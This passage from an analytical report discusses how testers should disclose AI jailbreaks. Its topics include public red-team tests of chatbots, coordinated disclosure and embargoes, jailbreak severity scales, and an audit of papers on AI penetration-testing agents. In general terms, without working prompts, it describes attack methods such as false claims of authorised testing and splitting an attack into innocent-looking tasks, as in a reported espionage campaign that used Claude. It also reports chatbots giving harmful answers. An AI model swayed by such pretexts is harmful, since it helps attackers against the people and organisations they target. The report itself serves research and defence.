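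GAO's test partly fits this description. FedScoop reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts and found that roughly a third had produced benign answers, a third refusals and a third something less harmful than the investigators wanted. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and found that three, or about 1%, fell short of its policies. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that investigators had still obtained the information they wanted. Both sides can be right, because a filter that seldom fails can still give a persistent person the information they want.

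Readers need to know how many attempts the tester made and how many succeeded, including any attempts on prompts that the tester later dropped. Even if a prompt produces nothing harmful in 20 attempts, as 24 of CCDH's prompts did, the true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be as high as 14%.

### The argument for publicity

Defenders of public demonstrations argue that people rely on developers' claims about safety, that developers can silence the testers they invite, and that public exposure gets failures fixed. They conclude that outsiders should test filters and publish what they find.

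The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots. Use alone doesn't show that anyone relies on a safety claim, and few teenagers are likely to have read OpenAI's safety reports. The argument that people rely on these claims is strongest for features that change what other people do. A parent who links an account to receive alerts may watch the child less closely, so a false promise of alerts could leave the child worse off than no promise. Where filters are meant to block help with weapons, the people at risk depend on them even though they may never have used a chatbot.

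Developers can use non-disclosure agreements and contracts to silence many of the testers they invite, though some private findings still reach the public. Testers who publish their results can also face pressure. According to Punto Informatico, CCDH left Grok out of its test of ten chatbots because of a legal dispute with Grok's developer. The test therefore provided no evidence about Grok's safety, but readers who saw no result for it might have wrongly assumed that it had passed.

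Some evidence supports the claim that public exposure leads to fixes, though the timing seldom proves the cause. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (August 2025) called for meaningful age restrictions. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month and said in January 2026 that it would use a model to estimate users' ages. However, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had also sued the company in August 2025. Character.AI moved to end open-ended chats for minors in October 2025, a month after campaigners published tests of its chatbots, but it was also facing lawsuits. Meta said it took steps after the CNN test, which links a fix to a demonstration more directly, though this is the company's own account.

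Later tests suggest that the changes were incomplete. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections, on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT shortly before the launch and again afterwards with the same prompts, more than 4,000 in all. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed and some got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have.

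CCDH also tested the teen version for its report *Safety Not Found*. It registered accounts for 13-year-olds in Ireland, the United States, Britain and Canada and linked each one to a parent's account. Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un "adolescente"* reports that about 41% of responses were harmful, and 82% when the researchers added pretexts such as homework. The 41% is lower than the 53% in *Fake Friend*, but the two tests reached the model in different ways, so the drop may not reflect safer behaviour. OpenAI said it was studying the results, welcomed independent testing and doubted that this method supported general conclusions.

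Demonstrations can also influence courts and legislatures, which can force changes that a company would not make voluntarily. CCDH says its *Fake Friend* research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026). Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union child-safety site, carried a summary of CCDH's tests. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's investigation, promised an early hearing on AI safety when she takes over the Senate's homeland security committee. None of this had led to a new law by early December 2026, and a lawsuit that cites a demonstration may still fail.

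Private reports can also prompt fixes, as AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 did before its release. Publicity is most useful when a developer denies a failure, delays a repair or advertises a protection that doesn't work. It is also useful when the failure affects what parents or customers should do now, because a private report doesn't help them until the company acts. These are reasons to tell the public that a filter fails, but showing them everything the filter let through needs a further reason.

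### Proof without usable detail

Testers can show that a filter failed without teaching readers how to repeat the failure or giving them an answer they could use. They can name the model and version, describe the general kind of request, and report the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the results. If readers doubt the scoring, an independent expert can examine the outputs and report whether they were accurate and complete.

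GAO reported that four chatbots supplied information for attacks and that experts considered the plans workable, but it did not publish enough detail for readers to build the bomb. Without that detail, outsiders can't repeat the test or settle OpenAI's complaint about who contributed what. Giving the full record to a few qualified reviewers would reduce this problem without making the instructions public.

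*Fake Friend* printed all 60 prompts and many of the chatbot's answers. The prompts let other researchers repeat the test, an advantage over GAO's approach. The answers add less to the evidence. A parent can understand that ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated child without reading it, and the count of 638 harmful responses would have been just as informative with the dangerous advice removed.

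Detail matters more when people disagree about how serious a failure is, as they did over Fable 5. But only specialists who can compare the detail with existing tools need it, and they can read it in private. A tester who publishes without the developer's involvement can choose those specialists, as GAO did. This avoids doubts about specialists picked by the developer, though readers then have to trust the tester's choice.

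## Disclosure: what is published, to whom and when

A tester who leaves the dangerous detail out of a publication still has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before publishing. Software security researchers debated the same questions long before chatbots existed and settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes later. Most proposals for AI adopt this approach.

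### How software security handles a flaw

The person who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the software's maintainer. Both sides then keep it secret for a limited time, called the embargo, while the maintainer writes a fix. Once the fix is released, the maintainer or the finder publishes a description of the flaw so that users know why they need the update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

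The embargo needs a deadline, because without one a company could leave a flaw unfixed for years while the finder could not warn anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the arrangement as a compromise, reached after a long struggle, in which researchers agreed to delay publication and companies gave up the power to suppress a finding forever.

Some flaws affect products from many companies, and the finder may not know every company affected. The Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has acted as a go-between since 1988. It accepts the report, contacts the companies, helps arrange a shared embargo and publishes an advisory after the fixes are released. A single company therefore cannot keep the flaw secret by refusing to cooperate.

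Anthropic's terms for flaws it finds in other people's software illustrate current deadlines. Until the end of 2026, maintainers have 90 days before Anthropic publishes. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the period falls to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest in January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after seven days. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator and publishes when the deadline passes.

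Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a repair before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install the update. The security firm VulnCheck reports that this wait was previously 45 days, and that the many exceptions made the real deadline hard to work out. When VulnCheck checked, maintainers had received only 1,596 of the 23,019 possible flaws found by Anthropic's AI, because people still have to confirm each one.

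An embargo can fail even when everyone acts responsibly. On 24 November 2021, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported a serious flaw, later called Log4Shell, in Log4j, a logging component inside thousands of software packages. According to a timeline from HHS, the US health department, the first known attack came on 1 December, four days before the repaired version. Somebody posted working attack code on GitHub on 9 December. ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j* adds that people had discussed the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and shared a redacted screenshot of an attack, which forced the maintainers to speed up the fix.

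### Where AI models differ from ordinary software

A repaired safety filter may still miss a reworded version of the same prompt, whereas a software patch usually removes a specific error and stops the old attack from working. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how much work the next jailbreak will take, so a partial repair can still be well worth making.

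Partial repairs make it harder to decide when an embargo should end, because the developer can always say the work isn't finished and the finder can always say the flaw has been fixed well enough. A fixed date avoids this argument. The two sides could also agree on a test in advance, such as requiring the filter to block a certain share of reworded versions of the attack.

When an AI model runs on the developer's own servers, a new filter protects every user as soon as the developer switches it on. Users don't have to install anything, so there is no obvious need for the extra 30 days that Anthropic allows after a software patch. For a jailbreak that works on only one hosted model, the embargo could reasonably be shorter than for most software flaws.

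Many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models. If one company repairs its filter and the finder then publishes, users of a slower company's model are exposed. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* already asks people who find conventional security flaws affecting several AI services to report separately to each company. A finder with good contacts can manage this, but it leaves nobody responsible for setting a common publication date. 0DIN runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, and its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a severity score from zero to ten that rises with the number of companies affected.

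Coordinated disclosure works worst when a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. The developer can train a safer successor but cannot recall the copies, so an embargo that lasts until everyone has a repaired model would never end. A private report can still help the developer decide whether to release the next model's weights, and companies that host the current model can add their own classifiers. Publishing the prompt may add less danger than it would for a model whose weights are private, because people with the weights can often remove the trained refusals by other means.

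### Five levels of detail

A tester can publish a failure at several levels of detail. In the table, the danger generally increases from top to bottom.

| What the tester publishes | What readers can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a filter failed | Very little, unless the developer confirms it | A reason to keep looking |
| The category of harm and the success rate | Whether the number of attempts supports the claim, and how models or versions compare | A better idea of which model and subject to try |
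| The general method | Whether the test resembles ordinary use, and whether the weakness was already known | A direction for their own search |
| The exact prompts | Whether the failure happens again when someone else tries | A working jailbreak, until developers block it |
| The harmful outputs | Whether the answers are accurate, complete and hard to find elsewhere | The dangerous information itself |

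Whether a jailbreak prompt or its output is more dangerous to publish can change over time. A universal jailbreak can produce many dangerous answers, so in its first week the prompt may do more damage than any one output. The prompt loses most of its value once every affected developer has blocked it, so it can make sense to publish it after an embargo. A correct recipe for a weapon remains dangerous however good the filters become, so waiting does not make it safer to publish. An output that repeats a school textbook is harmless at any time.

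For most public purposes, it is enough to publish the harm category and success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI had found universal jailbreaks in two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each could be jailbroken for under $300. A company choosing a model can use this result without seeing the prompts.

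FAR.AI named the models it compared, so readers can tell which are safer, but attackers also learn which two to try. The US Government Accountability Office avoided this by not revealing which chatbot had produced each of its attack plans, but its readers could not tell which product was safer. FAR.AI's choice seems reasonable because it used techniques that were already public, so a determined attacker could have made the same comparison. Naming the models also gives the developers of the weaker ones a commercial reason to improve them.

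The general method is the hardest level to judge. An attacker learns almost nothing new from "the tester used role-play". But if a tester explains how several known techniques fit together, a skilled reader may be able to rebuild the jailbreak. The tester will find this hard to notice because they already know the missing parts. A sensible precaution is to give the draft to a colleague who hasn't seen the jailbreak and ask them to reconstruct it.

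Different readers can also receive different levels of detail. The developer needs the prompts, because it can't easily repair a weakness it can't reproduce. It may not need the complete outputs. A government may need to know how severe the failure is and which models it affects, but usually not how to repeat it.

### Where a finder could report a jailbreak in late 2026

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. The official routes were the two biology bounties, which came with non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks.

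Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Those programmes cover conventional flaws, such as a way to read another user's account. Somebody who gets Gemini to explain a chemical weapon therefore has no established procedure for reporting it, although one exists for reporting a break-in to Google's servers.

Google says a disclosure programme is not the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons inside its products, which at least attach each report to the answer that caused it. This presumably helps Google's staff see what went wrong.

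Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's buttons for reporting unsafe answers. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out what happens next. A separate form lets users report unlawful content, with a warning that Google may take no action. Both routes are a poor fit for a universal jailbreak, because they deal with individual answers and give the finder no way to describe the method behind them, which is what Google would need to know.

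They also dispute Google's premise, since some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google may still be right that a thorough repair takes a long time and several kinds of expertise. That would justify a longer embargo, but it does not explain why a finder should have no one to report to.

A reporting address doesn't guarantee a substantive reply. xAI told people to report problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

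xAI may have acted on the report without telling the finder. He had no way of knowing whether the company had fixed the problem or never read his email, or whether an embargo was protecting anybody. Acknowledging the report and giving him a date for the next update would have taken xAI very little effort.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that silence may also have a legal motive. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could later be used against them in a negligence suit. In April 2026, OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its full support after public criticism. This suggests that developers worry about liability, but it's weak evidence about why one company didn't answer one email, which an overworked safety team would explain just as well.

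The Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies only partly reflect these differences. In the nonprofit's Summer 2026 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, while Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Google got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic even though it had no comparable route for jailbreaks, so the grade evidently depends on many other factors.

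Anthropic has promised to respond faster to serious reports. It plans to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and add temporary protections quickly when someone confirms a serious jailbreak, according to *公開3日で停止した「Claude Fable 5」が復活 AI脱獄の採点ルールも稼働* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT. It will also share serious cases with the US government. A temporary block could shorten the time a secret jailbreak is usable, even if a lasting repair takes weeks.

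### FLARE-AI and the clearinghouse proposal

An outside body could save finders from dealing with each company separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that academics at six American universities released in July 2026. It feeds reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, so a finder doesn't need to know anyone at the companies.

FLARE-AI is at an early stage and can't make a developer respond. CERT/CC has influence over software companies partly because they expect it to publish vulnerabilities eventually. That threat is weaker for a biological jailbreak, because CERT/CC could hardly publish the working prompt. It could still announce that a named company had left a serious jailbreak unfixed for three months, which might embarrass the company enough to make it act.

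Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a dedicated clearinghouse to do more than pass on reports. A case would go through it roughly as follows:

1. A finder submits a jailbreak at any time of year. The clearinghouse checks who the finder is and agrees limited secrecy terms.
2. It grades the jailbreak on a standard scale, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers would really work.
3. It tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair.
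4. It helps developers share protections, for example by hosting examples on which they can train their classifiers.
5. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder publish and pays a bounty from money the developers have contributed.

The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them. At present, outsiders can hardly tell a developer that fixes fifty reported jailbreaks in a week from one that ignores them all.

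The proposal has drawbacks that its supporters don't fully address. A single organisation holding working jailbreaks for every major model would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Each additional recipient of a report also makes a leak more likely. A clearinghouse that depends on developers for its bounty money may find it hard to criticise them, as evaluators do when they rely on companies for access.

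Whether to inform governments at the same time as developers became a harder question after June 2026, when Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to the model's withdrawal within days. A developer might resist a system that could lead to another withdrawal order before it had read the report. The proposal partly addresses this by having specialists grade the jailbreak before anyone is notified. Officials would then have an independent assessment of its severity, which they lacked in the Fable 5 case.

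Companies already share some information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind exchange information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to reveal how much they use it. The agreement could help a jailbreak report reach several companies, but only after the finder has persuaded one of them to accept the report.

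### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

An embargo, a bounty and a warning to the government all depend on how serious the jailbreak is. Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework in July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, so that developers and officials could describe a jailbreak in the same terms. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The levels run from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, critical, and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

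- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
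- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is public.

The capability gain axis concerns expertise in hacking, while the ease of weaponisation axis concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak might greatly help an experienced hacker but need so much careful prompting that few hackers could use it.

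If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives one of Anthropic's examples, a database attack that common tutorials already explain. A tester could post that jailbreak on X without raising its rating. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, those outputs would presumably score zero too.

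Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell. In December 2021, the gain would have been large if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak provides no gain. Sensible embargoes may therefore become shorter as other models improve.

Publication directly affects the score. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt, rated CJS-4, that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. A trusted tester could instead have found this prompt and told only Anthropic. The letters in the table stand for the points on each axis.

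| | Kept confidential | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | G | G |
| Breadth | B | B |
| Ease of weaponisation | W | W |
| Discoverability | 0 | D (full marks) |
| Total | G + B + W | G + B + W + D |

The model and the prompt are identical in both columns, but publication adds D points. The confidential version would also reach CJS-4 only if the public total exceeds that level's threshold by at least the number of points publication adds. If the confidential version would rate one level lower, posting the prompt makes the rated danger several times greater. A lower rating isn't a good reason for a developer to postpone the fix, because a leak could quickly raise the rating.

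Anthropic can raise the calculated level if, for instance, the jailbreak produces a dangerous new vulnerability in widely used software, cannot be fixed quickly, or becomes much worse when combined with another flaw. This helps when the jailbreak is unlikely to stay secret.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft of November 2026 uses four similar axes, each scored from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum groups capability gain and scope as severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery as likelihood. Capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can go. The forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the draft before then. It also stresses that a jailbreak given a zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

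This warning matters because both scales measure help with cyberattacks. A message that encourages a teenager to attempt suicide may lead to their death, even though it gives no one a new technical capability. A general rating for jailbreaks would need another way to score such harms, or some of the worst failures would be scored as trivial.

Resilient Cyber, whose author helped found a rival scoring project, also objects that the companies whose models the scale rates write and maintain it, so outsiders may doubt the results. Its second objection draws on CVSS, which many organisations used to decide what to repair first even though it does not account for whether attackers are using a flaw or what the flaw could damage. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer service chatbot than in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. A severity level can help people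 set an embargo, but they also need to know where the model is running and whether anyone is already exploiting the jailbreak.

### Ten finders and one decision to publish

Coordinated disclosure depends on everyone who finds a jailbreak keeping to it, and several people may find the same one. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the resulting problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the person with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone. The group can therefore do something harmful even if every member means well and most judge correctly.

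Suppose ten people independently find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and that publishing the prompt would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty finders it would be about 88%. To bring the risk for ten finders down to 10%, each would have to reduce their own chance of a mistake to about 1%.

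These figures assume that the finders' mistakes are independent. If all ten read the same persuasive article in favour of publication, they may all make the same judgement, right or wrong. If their judgements always matched, the chance of publication would stay at 10%. For a group with partly shared views, it would lie between 10% and the figure for independent mistakes.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that when several people can each decide alone whether to publish something, each should give weight to what the others think, for example by discussing the decision and following the majority. People who find a jailbreak seldom know who else has found it. A clearinghouse that received the same technique from five people could ask them to agree on a publication date. Five submissions would also show that the technique was fairly easy to find, which is a reason to shorten the embargo,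 since criminals may well have found it too.

The opposite danger is that nobody reports a jailbreak the developer needs to know about. Suppose each of the ten finders has only a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 35% chance that nobody does. Decisions to stay silent are less likely to be independent than rash decisions to publish, because the same contracts and legal fears affect many finders at once. If all ten always make the same choice, the chance that nobody reports the jailbreak rises to 90%. Some finders may also assume that someone else has already reported it.

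Not publishing a jailbreak doesn't stop people who have already found it from using it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. They also cite Anthropic's warning that finders may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. Frustrated finders may also publish jailbreaks in retaliation or to force a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see an independent researcher's release of six Microsoft vulnerabilities in 2026 as an example of what can happen when a company treats finders badly.

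A finder can reduce both risks by deciding separately whether to tell the developer privately and whether to publish the prompt. A private report gives attackers nothing unless it leaks, so the finder has little reason to wait for anyone else's agreement before sending it. Publishing the exact prompt can't be undone, so it makes sense to consult other people first and treat their doubts as a reason to delay.

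Some finders get no reply to their reports, as happened to Barton-Cooper. Anthropic's rules for software suggest a workable approach in which the finder takes the report to an outside coordinator after about two weeks and keeps to a publication date. If the jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, the finder can announce the failure, the model, the category of harm and the company's lack of response on that date. Publishing the prompt as well would put more pressure on the developer, but most of the danger would fall on people who had no say in whether the company replied.

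## Ethical disclaimers and claims of good purpose

People who publish a jailbreak or a harmful answer usually say why they did it. An ethical disclaimer is a statement of the purpose of a test or publication, such as "for research only". It often appears beside warnings to readers and promises about how the tester handled the dangerous material. Readers may take the whole passage as a sign of care, though only parts of it are likely to make anyone safer.

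### Intentions, warnings and commitments

A disclaimer such as "for research purposes only" does not make a working universal jailbreak prompt safer to publish, because the danger depends on the prompt and on who reads it. Someone who wants to misuse the prompt can copy it and get the same answers with or without the disclaimer. The disclaimer may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of the author's aim, because anyone can write it and a malicious author has at least as much reason to include it as an honest one. It may help a little if a prosecutor later has to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, provided that the tester's conduct matched it.

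Writers use warnings to prepare readers for what follows or to ask them not to act on it. Warnings work best for people who want to protect themselves. For example, a parent who learns that an article quotes a suicide note can stop reading. Warnings do much less when the reader is the source of the danger, since a request not to misuse a recipe will hardly deter someone who is planning an attack.

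A checkable commitment is a statement about something the tester did or chose not to do, such as "we sent the prompts to the developer on 3 March" or "we have withheld the prompts". These statements can be false too, but the developer knows whether the prompts arrived, and anyone can search the published files for them. Some commitments are harder to check. For example, a tester who claims to have deleted the harmful outputs can't easily prove that no copy remains.

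Commitments like these can reduce harm, because a developer that has the prompts can start work on a fix and an attacker who doesn't have them must find their own. But a commitment can be true and still achieve very little, as when a tester emails the developer an hour before publishing and then says they told the company first. Dates and recipients therefore matter, and "we followed responsible disclosure practices" without either is closer to a statement of intention.

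### An audit of 54 papers

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito examined whether researchers who write about misuse also try to prevent it. They studied papers presenting AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. A language model chooses and carries out the steps of the attack. Anyone who obtains such an agent can use it on a system whose owner never agreed to a test, so its developers have more reason than most researchers to plan for misuse.

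Happe and Cito's database search in June 2026 produced 215 candidate papers, of which 35 qualified. They found 19 more by following citations to two early papers in the field. They scored all 54 papers, dated 2023 to 2026, on eleven points drawn from a well-known set of research ethics principles and from the rules of security conferences. Happe scored the papers first, two AI models then scored them using the same instructions, and Happe and Cito settled the disagreements. The results depend a good deal on one person's reading, although many of the points were fairly simple, such as whether a paper had an ethics section.

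| What the papers reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to protect the experiment and its immediate target | 91% |
| An ethics statement of some kind | 68% |
| The potential for misuse | 57% |
| Release of the code or of offensive prompts | 50% |
| A concrete step against misuse | 15% |

Of the papers, 37% had a separate ethics section and another 31% had ethical remarks scattered through the text, for a total of 68%. Concrete steps appeared in 15%, and included restricting access to the agent for security reasons and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. That share rises to 33% if general security advice also counts. It reaches 70% only if one also assumes that code was withheld as a precaution in every paper that didn't mention releasing it, which is very generous.

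Nine papers (17%) reported deliberately getting past a model's refusals so that the agent would work. None reported telling the model's developer. Three other papers reported that researchers had contacted developers about dangerous capabilities they had seen.

The audit can't show that nobody reported a bypass, because researchers may have sent an email without mentioning it in their papers. Happe and Cito therefore describe a gap in reporting and accuse no one of misconduct. Researchers also had few places to send such a report. Still, getting past a refusal seems to have become so routine that researchers did not think it worth reporting. Happe and Cito draw this conclusion themselves, and they know the practice at first hand because they wrote one of the two early papers, both of which used prompts to suppress refusals.

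Researchers who acknowledged the danger did not tend to withhold their work either. Among papers that released code or offensive prompts, 70% acknowledged the potential for misuse, compared with 44% of the rest. Each group had only 27 papers, so the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat an acknowledgement as a sign of restraint.

Security conferences have begun to tighten their ethics rules. In 2026, two leading conferences, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, required a separate ethics section, and six conferences reserved the right to reject papers that handled ethics poorly. USENIX also requires authors to list their mitigations or the risks they left unmitigated. Happe and Cito expect that authors will be able to meet most of these rules by writing more about harm without doing more to prevent it. The two researchers want authors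 to report bypasses to the model's developer, as they would report a software flaw, and to explain how defenders can protect themselves against the new tool.

### One researcher's reasons

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) explains why the developers of the models it tested received no report. In this small pilot study, one AI model attacked three others, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Four of the conversations ended in a jailbreak.

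The author withheld the exact prompts because reproducing them could help attackers without adding much for researchers, who can request the full material directly. The paper also omits descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks. It includes the general approaches because earlier research had already described them.

Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three companies before publishing, on the grounds that the attacks used widely known approaches and revealed no new technical flaw. This is a good reason not to delay publication, since a delay can't keep a known method secret, but it is a weaker reason for not telling the companies at all. A developer may know that an approach sometimes works without knowing that it works on its newest model for a particular task, and a report would have taken the author little effort. Not telling the companies also fits poorly with keeping the exact wording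 from readers, because wording dangerous enough to withhold is probably useful to the companies that could block it.

Withholding the prompts may also achieve less than it seems to, because the paper lists the attacking model, which the author trained to write such prompts, among its releases. Somebody with the necessary hardware could use that model to produce new ones. The paper also describes the conversation logs as public but states that the generated content was not distributed. A reader would have to open the logs to find out whether they contain the harmful answers, but a claim about files can at least be checked this way, unlike a claim about motives.

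### The disclaimer in a murder manual

American courts considered a far more extreme publication in the 1990s. Paladin Enterprises published *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers, in 1983. James Perry ordered a copy in 1992, and the next year he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million held in trust for the boy. Perry followed many of the book's instructions, and the victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

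The book carried a notice saying it was for information purposes only. A federal trial court dismissed the lawsuit in 1996. The court read the notice as an attempt to dissuade readers from acting on the instructions, according to *'Hit man manual' publisher wins dismissal in murder case* (1996), a report from the press-freedom group RCFP.

Paladin argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the lawsuit whatever the facts were. To get a decision on that point alone, it conceded that it had intended to attract and assist criminals, that it had intended and known that they would use the book to plan and commit murders for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. Hauprich's *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment* explains that these concessions applied only to that stage of the case, and that Paladin kept the right to contest them later. The families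 conceded in turn that Paladin had also meant to sell the book to crime writers, police officers and people who read about crime for entertainment.

The Fourth Circuit reversed the dismissal of *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* in 1997. It held that the First Amendment does not prevent a lawsuit against a publisher that gives detailed instructions for a crime with the specific purpose of helping people commit it. The case went back for trial, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1998. The publisher's insurer settled the following year, so no jury decided whether Paladin was liable.

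Paladin conceded that it wanted to help murderers, which makes the case a poor guide to most misuse demonstrations, such as a journalist's report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. Reason's *Free Speech Takes a Hit* suggested that the concessions had helped the judges who ruled against the publisher, and the judges expected similar evidence to be extremely rare. They wrote that news reporting could never create this kind of liability, however explicit it was. They also accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes protect a publisher who merely knew that someone could misuse the information (*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013).

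The Fourth Circuit's ruling on *Hit Man* suggests that a disclaimer can't protect a publication if its contents and purpose contradict the disclaimer. The court judged that any passages in the book that expressed ideas were too few and isolated to matter legally. It cited an earlier ruling that a quotation from Voltaire at the front of an obscene book does not redeem the rest. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a short notice that a publication is for information purposes.

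But the publisher's intent mattered because the case was about who should pay for the harm. An honest publisher that sold the same text with a sincere disclaimer might have had a much better defence in court, although the instructions would have been just as useful to Perry.

The judges seem to have recognised that a good purpose does not make every detail safe to print. They quoted the book at length in their opinion to explain their decision, and nobody could have suspected them of wanting to help murderers, but they still left out parts of the passages to limit the danger of repeating them to the public.

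### Telling the model that a test is authorised

Testers also state their good purpose to the model. A user might write that they are an authorised tester and need an answer to check a company's defences. The model usually cannot confirm this. In all four successful attacks that Owiredu-Ashley recorded, the attacking model presented the harmful request as legitimate academic or professional work.

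Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more serious case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer systems. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators got Claude to take part by claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

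The false claim helped the group get past Claude's trained refusals, but Anthropic reports that the accounts' sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days and notified affected organisations. By then, the group had stolen data from some of its victims.

Training the model to distrust such claims would only partly solve the problem, because genuine testers say the same things. Their job is to imitate criminals, so they also break into systems, steal passwords and write attack code. In its July 2026 account of Fable 5's filters, Anthropic explained that the difference lies in who is doing the work and "under what authorization". A classifier can't reliably determine either from the request. Anthropic therefore chose to block penetration testing and similar high-risk work on Fable 5 until it could better limit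 access to people it knew to be trustworthy.

### What a credential adds to a claim

Under verified access, the developer, or someone it trusts, checks who a user is in advance and then relaxes some of the filters for them. OpenAI's arrangements for vetted biologists and Anthropic's Project Glasswing are examples. A credential checked in advance has an advantage over a user's unverified claim of good purpose.

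Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for help with a security test, and 10% of them are attackers. The odds that a given person is an attacker are 1 to 9. When the model learns something new about the person, those odds change as follows:

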